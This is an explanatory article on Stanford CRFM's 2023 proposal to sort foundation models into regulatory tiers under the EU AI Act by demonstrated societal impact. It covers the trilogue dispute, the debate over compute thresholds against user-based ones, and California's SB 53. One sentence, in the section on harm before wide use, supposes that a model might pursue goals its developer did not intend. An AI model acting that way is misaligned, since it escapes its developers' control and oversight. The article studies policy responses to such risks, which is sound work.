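# Stanford CRFM's 2023 proposal for tiered regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act

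## What were EU negotiators arguing about when Stanford proposed tiers?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in April 2021. By the autumn of 2023, the final negotiations had stalled over what the law should require of companies that build foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. Several negotiators favoured sorting these models into tiers, each with its own legal duties, and reserving the heavier duties for an upper tier. The negotiators had not agreed on how to decide which models belonged in the upper tier.

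Researchers at Stanford University addressed the problem in two papers in November and December 2023. Rishi Bommasani wrote the first, "Drawing Lines: Tiers for Foundation Models", alone. Bommasani and four colleagues wrote the second, which proposed that the AI Act use a model's demonstrated impact on society as the main test for the upper tier. Both papers came from the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), part of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Bommasani and Liang, *Reflections on Foundation Models*, 2021). The center coined the term "foundation model" in a 2021 report.

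### Models with no single use

That report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), defines a foundation model as one that developers train on broad data, generally by having it predict parts of the data from other parts, and that they or others can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. One of the report's examples is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). GPT-3 could do a passable job on many tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for, given only an instruction in ordinary language.

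The Commission drafted the AI Act for systems with a specific intended purpose. Its original text classed a stand-alone system as high-risk if that purpose created a high risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and if the system operated in one of the areas the law listed. This works well enough for a program that sorts job applications, because its maker knows what it is for. A foundation model has no such purpose. One customer may use it to sort job applications and another to write advertising copy, and the company that chooses the use is often not the company that built the model. If the law binds only the company that chooses the use, that company has to answer for training data and design choices it never saw.

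National governments tried to close the gap within the original scheme. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), they first considered placing certain obligations on general-purpose AI that might end up in a high-risk system. The Czech government, which chaired the Council of the EU in the second half of 2022, went further, proposing that such AI meet all the obligations of a high-risk system. According to another law firm, CMS, rules based only on intended use then came to seem insufficient once generative AI reached the general public.

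### What training compute measures

One candidate criterion for sorting models into tiers was training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Faster chips shorten a training run but don't change the number of operations it requires.

The distinction is easy to miss because engineers also write "FLOPS" for operations per second, a measure of hardware speed. This confusion also appeared in the negotiations. *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement from the European AI Forum, an industry association, spelled out the term as operations per second while discussing a rule about how much computation goes into training.

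For a language model, a common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Running the model forward to make a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward from the error to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A compute threshold moves a model into a stricter tier once its training compute passes a set number. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a model would need about 32 times as much training compute as this one to reach it.

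The formula covers one training run, but developers now do much more than that. In guidelines issued two years after the dispute, the European Commission (2025) explains what compute providers should count when deciding whether a model belongs in the upper tier. As a general rule, they should include all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts. Computation used only for safety tests does not. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error.

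### From equal duties to tiers

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, with 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. Parliament added the term "foundation model" to the legal text, in a new Article 28b, and attached duties to every such model regardless of its risk category. A provider would have had to disclose the model's capabilities and limitations, its foreseeable risks, the computing power used in training and its results on benchmarks, among other things. There was no upper tier, so a small company's model would have faced the same requirements as GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model.

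Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the national governments, and with the Commission. Spain negotiated for the governments because it held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023. The three institutions negotiate in closed meetings called trilogues, so the public record consists largely of leaked papers and what participants told journalists.

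Tiers appeared in that record at the start of October. *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), by the advocacy group Open Future, relayed the French outlet Contexte's account of the trilogue on 2 and 3 October. Contexte reported that the Commission had orally suggested good practices for foundation models, such as documentation and testing, with further obligations, such as outside audits, in a second tier. Gulf News similarly reported before the next round that negotiators had backed extra constraints on the biggest systems, to address the most powerful models without overburdening start-ups. It compared the plan to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which reserves its strictest controls for the largest platforms. Its sources stressed that nobody had yet put the agreement in writing.

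Spain supplied something on paper on 17 October, when, as the Brussels news site Euractiv reported, it circulated possible compromises for the trilogue of 24 October. The European AI Forum described three tiers:

- All foundation models would carry transparency requirements, including documentation of the model and of its training.
- "Very capable" foundation models, which Spain proposed to identify by computing power, would carry additional requirements, with outside testers probing them for weaknesses.
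- General-purpose AI systems in wide use would form a class of their own, with thresholds for the number of registered business or retail users.

Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a lobbying paper from the same month, refers to the last of these as general-purpose systems "at scale". Google wanted negotiators to drop this class and objected to using either compute or user numbers to measure risk. The class matters for judging how original the Stanford proposal was, because negotiators were already discussing a test that counted users about six weeks before the December paper. However, Spain applied that test to AI systems and kept compute as the test for the underlying models.

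The trilogue of 24 October seemed to bring the sides close to agreement on tiers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). In early November Spain wrote a first draft of the obligations, which called the most powerful models "high-impact" foundation models. Euractiv revealed the draft on 7 November. A day later the offices of Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led the file for Parliament, sent colleagues a reply with criteria for deciding which models were high-impact. DLA Piper lists four: training data size, number of parameters, computing resources and benchmark performance. The Commission would work out how to measure these and adjust the thresholds as the technology changed.

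All four criteria describe the model or how its developer made it, and none measures how many people use it. DLA Piper presents the list as incomplete, so the reply may have included user numbers, but they were not among the criteria that drew attention.

### The breakdown of 10 November

Two days after the reply, on Friday 10 November, the talks broke down. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that two member states wanted the tiered approach withdrawn and that Parliament's representatives ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German MEP, told IAPP that when he left the room he would have given the law at most a 10% chance of passing. According to IAPP, France and Germany led the resistance. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) also lists Italy among the states that refused tighter rules on foundation models that day.

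About a week later, Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a joint "non-paper", which is an informal document that governments circulate during negotiations. They argued that the risks lie in the application of AI systems and not in the technology, which was the logic of the Commission's original draft. They opposed a two-tier approach outright and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would have to produce a model card, a document that gives such facts as the number of parameters, the intended use, the known limitations and the results of studies on bias. A public body could check that developers applied the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. Governments could add them after an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the code and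 did not correct the breaches, but only after an impact assessment.

Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, argued on industrial grounds that Europe should regulate only the uses of AI if it wanted to "play in the top AI league", according to a Reuters report published as Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023). According to the report, the three governments also disliked the idea of a code that would at first bind only the major, mostly American, providers, because customers might then trust smaller European firms less. Reuters traced that idea to Parliament's discussions in June, but this is hard to reconcile with the text Parliament adopted that month, which placed duties on all foundation models.

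Two young European developers, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had a direct interest in the outcome. Mistral complained loudly about the burden of compliance, and IAPP reports that France and Germany argued that home-grown companies like it would suffer. Aleph Alpha had signed the European AI Forum's October statement, which took a milder position than the German government later did. The signatories said they did not oppose tiers, but they rejected compute as the dividing line and proposed to divide models by openness. Developers who published their model and its risk documentation would have few other obligations, while developers of closed models would face outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards.

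Businesses were divided over the three governments' position. Stanford CRFM (2023) notes in its December paper that developers within the trade association DigitalEurope opposed two tiers, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized firms, wanted requirements on foundation models. Small firms mostly build on other companies' models, so requirements on the developers of those models spare them some compliance work.

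### The Commission's compromise and the Stanford papers

The Commission tried to restart the talks on Sunday 19 November with a compromise that borrowed from both camps. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". The definition, as quoted by DLA Piper, covered models able to perform "a wide range of distinctive tasks", however the developer released them. The compromise treated a general-purpose AI system separately, as a product built on such a model. Every general-purpose model would need up-to-date technical documentation in the form of model cards, and codes of practice would set out the details. Both measures reflected the three governments' own ideas. But the Commission also kept an upper tier, which those governments had rejected, and now applied it to models with "systemic risks".

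Parliament's negotiators replied on 24 November that they could accept codes of practice as a complement to binding transparency rules for all foundation models, but not as a substitute. They also wanted small firms, civil society and academics to help draft the codes. Another technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models*.

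Bommasani's "Drawing Lines" appeared in the same month that Spain produced its "high-impact" class and three of the largest member states turned against tiers altogether. The joint proposal followed on 1 December. One of its five authors, Marietje Schaake, had sat in the European Parliament for ten years. The group presented the text as possible common ground between the negotiators, not as the law they would have written themselves. They had little time to persuade anyone, because the member states' ambassadors were due to discuss foundation models that same day and what might be the final trilogue was set for 6 December (Agence Europe, *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*).

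## What did the Stanford papers propose?

The December paper, *Towards compromise*, proposes disclosure duties for nearly every developer of a foundation model, heavier duties for a few, and a rule for telling the two groups apart. Bommasani laid the groundwork in November in "Drawing Lines". In *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024) described that essay as their thinking on how tiers could make regulation proportionate, meaning that a developer's duties match the risk its models create.

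### The groundwork in "Drawing Lines"

The December authors cite "Drawing Lines" for the point that lawmakers can design tiers in many ways. Bommasani later helped to sort those ways into groups, as a lead writer of a report that California's governor had requested. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, distinguish four kinds of dividing line:

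- properties of the developer, such as its number of employees
- the cost of making the model, for which training compute is the most common measure
- properties of the model itself, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities
- the model's impact, such as the number of its commercial users

The list dates from 2025, but it fits the ideas circulating in Brussels in 2023. Spain's compute test measured cost, and Parliament's negotiators added benchmark performance, which is a property of the model. The Stanford group instead proposed basing the tiers on impact.

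In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues also cite "Drawing Lines" for two judgements about compute. First, training compute is a weak guide to risk because it does not reflect how developers distribute a model or how widely it is used across the economy. Second, if regulators use compute at all, it works best as an easy first filter for finding developers who may need closer scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues cite other works for the same judgements, so the wording is the 2025 report's and may not match the 2023 essay's. Still, the first judgement leads towards the December proposal, because if risk depends partly on what happens to a model after training, regulators need a measure they can take after training.

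### A text written for compromise

Bommasani wrote the December paper with Schaake, the computer scientists Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang, and the law professor Daniel Ho. They thought it "myopic" to leave every duty with the companies that build applications. They argued that foundation model developers play an outsized role in the industry and often have the bargaining power to shape the contracts their customers sign.

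Stanford CRFM took most of the lower tier from Parliament's text, and the two-tier structure and the idea of outside audits from Spain. It also pointed out that Italy, France and Germany opposed tiers but had put disclosure at the centre of their own plan. Because the group was seeking common ground, the proposal is better evidence of what it thought the negotiators could accept than of the law it would have preferred.

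### Disclosure by nearly every developer

The lower tier, called the generic tier, would cover any commercial developer and any other well-resourced organisation. A developer offering a model in the EU would register it in a public EU database, alongside high-risk AI systems. The developer would also publish a transparency report on its own website, in the database and wherever it distributed the model.

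The authors wanted to exempt developers with very few resources, such as students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups. They did not work out the terms of the exemption, because they were writing about organisations with a substantial effect on society.

The papers started with disclosure mainly because regulators "cannot govern what we cannot see". In October 2023, CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what developers make public, had found widespread secrecy. Companies that build on a model also need information about it to meet their own legal duties.

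Because the negotiators were arguing about the burden on companies, the authors gave each item in the transparency report an informal cost rating, either "minimal" or "some". They rated only the marginal cost, meaning the expense on top of what most developers already do for themselves or their customers. These were the main items:

| What the developer would disclose | Cost rating | The authors' reasoning |
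|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Some | Developers should already record them, but disclosure may need legal review because of possible liability |
| Summary of the training data, including its size | Some | Better software should lower the cost before the law applies |
| Computing power, hardware and training time | Minimal | Developers probably track compute already for business decisions |
| Energy use and emissions, or the hardware's owner and location | Minimal | Developers know who supplies their computing, though the location may be harder to establish |
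| Capabilities and limitations | Minimal | Developers should already report these so that customers can use the model sensibly |
| Foreseeable risks and the measures taken against them | Some | Developers should report these to coordinate with the companies that build on the model |
| Performance on benchmarks | Minimal | Developers already run tests, and outside services should make testing cheaper |
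| Permitted and prohibited uses and users | Minimal | This is very basic information |

The remaining items include the model's name and size, the kinds of input and output it handles, its distribution channels and the EU countries where it is available. People who use the model directly through an interface should also know that they are dealing with an AI system and which content is machine-generated. The authors rated thirteen of the sixteen items "minimal" and three "some".

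These ratings are expert estimates. The authors counted the technical work of gathering the information but not the cost of lawyers, and they warned that their figures might be wrong for some developers. Leaving out legal costs matters most for data sources, where they expected legal review. The ratings agree with an earlier Stanford CRFM assessment, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), which found that developers could feasibly comply with Parliament's draft. But the two papers share several authors, so the agreement adds little independent support. The authors also challenged developers who complained of high costs to name the specific items responsible, and this challenge is more convincing.

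Parliament wanted developers to explain why certain risks "cannot be mitigated". The Stanford text changed this to "are not mitigated", which the authors described as weaker. The new wording was arguably stricter in one respect, since developers would also have to explain why they had not reduced risks they could have reduced. The Stanford text also allowed developers who could not get emissions figures from their cloud supplier to state instead who ran the hardware and where. Others could then estimate the emissions from the location, the amount of hardware and the training time.

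Every developer in this tier would still report its training compute in FLOP, although the authors objected to using compute as the main test for the upper tier.

### Heavier duties for high-impact models

Developers of models in the upper, high-impact tier would have all the duties above and several more. They would publish a longer transparency report covering the behaviour they permit and prohibit in the model, how they manage risk, and the results of risk evaluations. The AI Office, a new EU body that would supervise these models, would choose the risk categories and the acceptable tests, and supply templates for the results.

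A developer would also have to use only datasets it had examined for suitability and possible bias. It would have to secure the model's parameters, algorithms, servers and data against theft and tampering, and watch for weaknesses in any outside code it relied on. It would also have to build in safeguards against generating illegal content and, once technical standards existed, reduce the model's energy use.

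Two kinds of testing would follow. In internal red-teaming, the developer's own testers would attack the model to find out how it fails, and the developer would report the results to the AI Office. For external audits, the AI Office would certify auditors as independent and qualified. It would then consult the auditor and the developer and decide case by case how much access the auditor needed. The developer would have to grant that access. The authors set no timetable for the audits.

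Finally, developers would report adverse events to a central government platform and give users and other outsiders a way to report them too. Adverse events are harms or failures that come to light once people use the model. Aviation authorities similarly collect reports of aircraft incidents. Bommasani and colleagues explain in the California report that such a system needs rules on which events count, what a report must contain, who must file it and who receives it. The December proposal specified who reports and where the reports go, but not which events count.

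Most of the upper tier's requirements are adapted from ones that Parliament wanted to apply to every foundation model. The authors replaced some of Parliament's requirements with red-teaming, audits and adverse event reporting, because they thought regulators would learn more about the risks that way. They borrowed red-teaming from the US executive order on AI of October 2023. They traced audits and adverse event reporting to a 2023 paper led by the Stanford researcher Neel Guha and co-written by Bommasani, Ho and Liang.

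### How a model would reach the upper tier

The tiering rule starts from two beliefs that the authors stated openly. They held that impact is the core reason for a government to scrutinise a model, and that lawmakers should be cautious because so much about foundation models is uncertain. The rule therefore splits the decision between lawmakers and the regulator:

1. Lawmakers would write into the Act that the threshold must rest on measures of demonstrated impact on society.
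2. The AI Office would choose the threshold, with the power to consult outside experts and other interested parties.
3. The AI Office could change the threshold quickly as circumstances changed, and the EU would give it the money and technical staff to do so.
4. Lawmakers could allow measures other than impact as a fallback, in case nobody could measure impact satisfactorily by the time the Act took effect, which the authors expected in 2025 or 2026.

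The authors were wary of letting technical standards bodies set the threshold, because a small group of companies might dominate the process. They did not specify the fallback measures, but compute was an obvious candidate because Spain had already proposed it.

The word "demonstrated" means that a new model would start in the generic tier, however much compute its developer had used, and would move up only after significant adoption. Under a compute threshold, a developer can work out before training whether the model will qualify. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that the number of users is hard to estimate before release. The delay works well enough for audits and incident reports but badly for the duties on training data, because the developer would have finished training before the model moved up.

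### Seven stand-ins for impact

Nobody can measure a model's effect on society directly, so the authors listed seven quantities that could stand in for it. They differ in who could supply the numbers:

- The developer already knows the number of customers or other entities paying for the model.
- A public register could supply the number of high-risk AI systems built on the model, the total number of people using those systems, and the number of high-risk areas, such as employment, that those systems cover.
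- The number of all applications built on the model, the total number of people using them, and the number of queries sent to the model would take more work. Developers would have to coordinate with the companies that distribute their models, or a body such as the AI Office would have to monitor the market.

The register would link entries for high-risk systems to entries for the foundation models they depend on. Suppose a company registers a program that ranks job applicants. As the provider of a high-risk system, it would have to declare which foundation model, if any, the program depends on. Its entry would add one to that model's count of high-risk systems. If it were the model's first entry from employment, it would also add one to the model's count of areas. To count users, each company would also have to report how many people used its system, a step the papers did not describe.

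Paying customers, total applications, total users and queries all measure how much a model is used. The three quantities tied to high-risk systems also reflect what people use it for. A model that answers millions of questions about recipes would have a high query count, while one that ranks job applicants for a few large employers might have a low count and still affect many people's lives. The Stanford researchers wanted tiers to reflect both the scale and the nature of the impact, but they did not explain how the AI Office should weigh one against the other.

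Bommasani and Liang already had some experience of tracking these links. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2024) describes a public database, released in March 2023, that records which datasets each model uses and which applications depend on each model. One entry links Microsoft's Bing search engine to GPT-4. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority used the database as its main means of monitoring the market for foundation models. By 2024 it covered 359 models but only 97 applications. The researchers compiled it mostly by hand, from papers, company announcements and press coverage. They found that companies often advertised a product as using generative AI, or a particular firm's models, without specifying which model. A legal duty to declare the model would provide that missing information for every company it covered.

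### Tracking open models

A developer who sells access to a model can count its customers, but one who lets anyone download the model may never learn who runs it. Stanford CRFM acknowledged that some of the seven quantities were harder to track for downloadable models, and responded with a comparison to scientific papers.

The developer of an open model cannot easily track who uses it, just as a researcher cannot easily track who uses a freely available paper. But other researchers cite the papers they depend on, and a service such as Google Scholar can collect and count those citations. Similarly, if everyone who built an application had to declare the foundation models behind it, the developer, the EU and the public could all see how many applications depended on each model, without the developer having to monitor anyone.

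The comparison with citations explains the mechanism well, but researchers cite one another in public documents because their profession expects it. Companies have no similar habit, so the count would depend on a legal duty and its enforcement. The register of high-risk systems would not be enough, since it would miss every application outside the high-risk areas. A count of declarations also would not measure how many people use each application, just as a citation count does not measure how many people read a paper.

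### The missing threshold and the missing price

The authors did not suggest how many customers, users or applications should place a model in the upper tier, explaining that developers disclosed too little about their models' impact for anyone to be precise. Instead they pointed to the Digital Services Act, whose extra duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Negotiators could see from this law that a test based on users was workable, but not which models the Stanford test would cover. With a compute threshold, they could at least estimate that.

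The Stanford researchers could not estimate the cost of complying with the upper tier, but they expected it to be small compared with the cost of building a high-impact model and running it at scale. This is plausible for the largest companies but less certain for a small developer whose inexpensive model becomes popular, because under an impact test the model's popularity would trigger the heavier duties regardless of the developer's budget.

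## Why base tiers on impact instead of compute, and why have tiers at all?

The usual case for tiers is proportionality. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues add that duties should not be so heavy that companies stop innovating or cannot comply. US law already uses tiers for companies. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from some record-keeping under federal labour law, and banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

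*Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, gives two reasons for regulating foundation models in tiers. Larger firms can better afford to comply, and a small firm with few customers will usually do less damage if something goes wrong. These reasons can conflict when a small firm's model has a great many customers, because the firm is less able to afford compliance but its model could do more damage.

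### Objections to the upper tier

The Stanford group also argued that companies building on a model cannot meet the obligations alone. In its October 2023 paper, Google had wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, with a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. Google argued that neither size nor popularity predicts risk. Two models may use the same amount of training compute, yet one will be much safer if its developer checked the data for bias and kept testing the model after release. A model with few users can do great harm if those users make decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people may use another for trivial tasks.

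These examples show that any threshold will put some models in the wrong tier. That is a serious problem if regulators use the threshold to decide which models are dangerous, but less so if they use it to choose which ones to examine more closely. Stanford's proposal used its upper tier partly for each purpose. Audits and red-teaming would reveal how risky a model was, but the rules on training data and illegal content would apply whatever the auditors found.

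If lawmakers insisted on an upper tier, Google wanted to base it on tests of what a model can do. It compared this to crash-testing a car instead of examining how the factory built it. But Google acknowledged that such tests were immature and that capability is different from risk, so its preferred measure was also a proxy for risk. It wanted voluntary codes to settle the details, which would have let the companies facing the heavier duties help decide which companies those duties covered.

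Google's complaint that nobody had defined the risk behind the tiers is harder to answer. Lawmakers can't judge whether a duty is proportionate unless they know which risk it is meant to reduce. The Stanford group named impact as the reason for scrutiny, but impact covers harms as different as unfair hiring and help with building a weapon, which call for different measures.

*Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023), by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, called for binding rules for foundation models but criticized Spain's "high-impact" class. Spain's draft defined the class by large amounts of training data and by complexity, capabilities and performance "well above the average". AlgorithmWatch found these terms too vague to apply and objected that they described the model rather than its effects on society, safety or fundamental rights. It also argued that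 more data and better performance can make a model safer, and that someone with bad intentions can do a lot of harm with an average model.

AlgorithmWatch also objected that under Spain's draft, developers could escape responsibility for how customers used their models by restricting those uses in their terms and making reasonable efforts to detect abuse. It also objected that the draft postponed monitoring for systemic risks until models became more powerful, although current models already raised concerns about personal data, inequality and the treatment of data workers.

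The Stanford proposal, published eleven days later, addressed the objection about society by basing tiers on a model's effects on people. It did less to reduce legal uncertainty because it left the threshold blank. AlgorithmWatch preferred dividing responsibility between developers and the companies that build on their models, which the proposal did not do. But AlgorithmWatch accepted that there were good arguments for varying duties by level of impact, so it mainly objected to how Spain had defined the tiers.

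### Two models and two lines

Suppose lawmakers can draw the line either at 10^25 FLOP of training compute or at 10,000 business users, and that two developers have released these invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
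| Business users | 200 | 40,000 |
| Tier with a line at 10^25 FLOP | Upper | Lower |
| Tier with a line at 10,000 business users | Lower | Upper |

The two rules give opposite results for these models. Model A has 3.6 times the compute needed to cross the compute threshold but only 2% of the users needed to cross the user threshold. Model B has less than half the required compute but four times the required users. Both models would be in the upper tier if crossing either threshold were enough, and neither would be if a model had to cross both.

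Which rule works better depends on the harm lawmakers want to prevent. If they are worried about unfair hiring, Model B deserves more attention, because a single flaw could affect applicants at thousands of companies. If they are worried about someone using a model to help build a weapon, Model A may matter more, because it is more likely to have the necessary ability and it would take only one malicious user among the 200 to misuse it.

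The count of business users also leaves out what those businesses do. Model A's 200 users might all be hospitals, for example. The Stanford group's count of high-risk systems would help, but Google had already objected to such a measure because it could put a developer under two sets of rules enforced by two regulators.

### The case against relying on compute

Stanford CRFM complained that debate about the Act too often turned into speculation about "phantom societal risks and phantom compliance costs". A test based on demonstrated impact avoids some of that speculation, because regulators would respond to a model people already depend on instead of having to predict what a given amount of compute will enable a model to do.

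Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at a given scale and could not do so reliably. Hooker also argued that no government had justified setting its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP rather than at some other number. Many models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP already produce toxic text and memorise private data, although larger models tend to do more of both.

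Hooker also compared models on a public leaderboard over two years and found that a growing number with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker attributed such results largely to better data and training methods. The comparison is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it appears, because it counts parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of text may have used as much compute as a larger one.

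Hooker's critique supports only part of the Stanford position. Hooker proposed an index combining several performance measures, rather than a test based on users. The threshold would move automatically to capture a set percentage of each year's models.

### The case for compute as a first filter

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested using compute thresholds before the Stanford papers appeared. Heim and Koessler later defended the idea most fully and responded directly to Hooker. They relied on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. Each relationship is imperfect, so they called compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

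They still preferred compute for practical reasons. Developers can calculate it easily and estimate it before training begins, and cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Training cost also rises with compute, so most small developers would fall below a compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's rough rate of $7 million per 10^25 operations, the final training run would cost about $25 million for Model A and $3 million for Model B, not counting staff or earlier experiments.

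Heim and Koessler proposed a limited use for compute, which was to identify the models that developers must report to regulators and test for dangerous capabilities. The necessary safeguards should then depend largely on the test results. They wanted lawmakers to address bias in hiring or education partly through rules on applications, where compute would usually be irrelevant. Much of the harm that an impact test is best at finding therefore falls outside the use they proposed for compute.

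They also compared compute with ten other measures, including the number of users. They rated user numbers as easy to measure, hard to manipulate, and closely related to some risks, especially accidents. They rated compute as only moderately correlated with risk, but still preferred it, mainly because user numbers aren't known until after a model is released.

### Harm before wide use

The main weakness of an impact test is that it can't move a model to a higher tier until the model has many users. Model B would move up a tier only after thousands of businesses had come to depend on it. This delay may be tolerable for a flaw that causes many small harms over time, because auditors can still find the flaw and the developer can correct it.

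Waiting for adoption before imposing stricter duties is much less tolerable for harms that need only one user, or none. Heim and Koessler pointed out that user numbers may not reflect the risk that someone steals a model before release, or that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The Stanford proposal required developers to protect a model's parameters from theft only in the upper tier, so this duty would have begun after adoption, although the parameters are worth stealing as soon as training ends. With a compute threshold, the developer knows before training that it needs strong security. A model used only inside the company that built it might never reach the upper tier under an impact test.

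The Stanford group's lower tier would have reduced the problem. Model A's developer would still have to publish its compute, capabilities and foreseeable risks when it put the model on the market. But nobody would have to audit the model or send red-team results to the AI Office. Heim and Koessler are right that for large and irreversible harms, regulators also need a measure they can use before the harm occurs.

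### A looser link between compute and capability

Regulators can measure compute early, but it is becoming a worse predictor of what the finished model can do. If training methods became four times as efficient, a developer could match Model A with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below the threshold. *Beyond FLOPs*, an April 2026 article by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s JOLT Digest, gives several examples of such gains. Google DeepMind's Griffin performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, can also reproduce powerful capabilities with a fraction of the compute.

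Heim and Koessler expected efficiency to improve gradually enough for regulators to adjust the threshold, but acknowledged that it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Lowering it would keep it tied to a given level of capability, but would also bring in more start-ups and academic groups. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, so more small developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold.

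Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that such improvements can have the same effect as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times. For Model B, that would be equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 to 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold, even if the extra work added little to the compute actually used. They replied that Model A's developer could use the same methods and stay ahead. They advised regulators to set the threshold with finished products such as ChatGPT in mind, and perhaps to leave a margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements.

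Computation at run time is harder to account for. A model may answer better if it works through intermediate steps or makes several attempts at a question, and none of that computation counts as training. Hooker warned that this could dramatically change a model's risks without changing its training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) extends the criticism to nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft. It argues that recent events have undermined the belief that progress comes mainly from ever larger initial training runs.

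Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the initial training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute. That advice is now outdated. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* that training a model to reason often improves its capabilities more per operation than other kinds of later training. Operations from different kinds of training are therefore no longer comparable, even if they are all counted. The total still separates models trained with very large amounts of compute from those trained with little, which may be enough for a first filter, but a low total is no longer good evidence that a model is safe to ignore.

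### What the California report recommends

Bommasani returned to the question in the California report of June 2025, this time without having to broker a deal. Ho and Liang, who had written the December proposal with him, were senior advisers. By default, the report advises choosing whichever of its four kinds of threshold (developer, cost, model or impact) fits the purpose of the law. Test results suit a law against misuse, for example, and measures of impact suit a law aimed at large-scale disruption.

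Bommasani and colleagues add three practical tests for a quantity: when it becomes known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because companies may decide that a law does not apply to them. The report notes that this happened under an earlier AI policy in New York.

Of the types of threshold it considers, the report comes closest to rejecting those based on characteristics of the developer. A threshold based on head count would miss small companies with influential models, such as DeepSeek, and could cover huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

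The report says that compute thresholds "should not be used alone" and supports them at most as a first filter. It adds that compute may still be the most attractive measure of cost, because data size and money spent are harder to compare between developers. This position is close to what Heim and Koessler recommended, although they were much more confident that compute was the best filter available.

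The 2025 report calls risk evaluations and observed impact "promising" but warns of practical problems. Regulators don't yet know which evaluations to trust, and developers may not know how people use their models, especially open ones. In 2023 the Stanford group wanted the Act to use impact as the main test. The 2025 report instead recommends that governments build the means to measure impact and keep the power to change a metric's threshold or replace the metric.

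Some people who commented publicly on the draft called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted them dismissed more firmly, but all acknowledged that the thresholds have significant flaws. In response, the proposal's criticism of relying on compute alone was strengthened.

### Compute and revenue in SB 53

California's legislature then combined compute with a measure of the developer's size. SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, was meant to implement the report's recommendations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). It became law on 29 September 2025, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. The law works in two steps:

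- **More than 10^26 operations.** A company that trains a foundation model with this much compute, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". It must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.
- **More than $500 million in annual revenue as well.** A frontier developer that passed this mark in the previous year, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments, and send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

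Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For such harms, it makes sense to use a measure that is available before release. But neither Model A nor Model B would be covered, because even Model A used only 36% of the required compute. Model B's 40,000 business users and its developer's revenue would make no difference.

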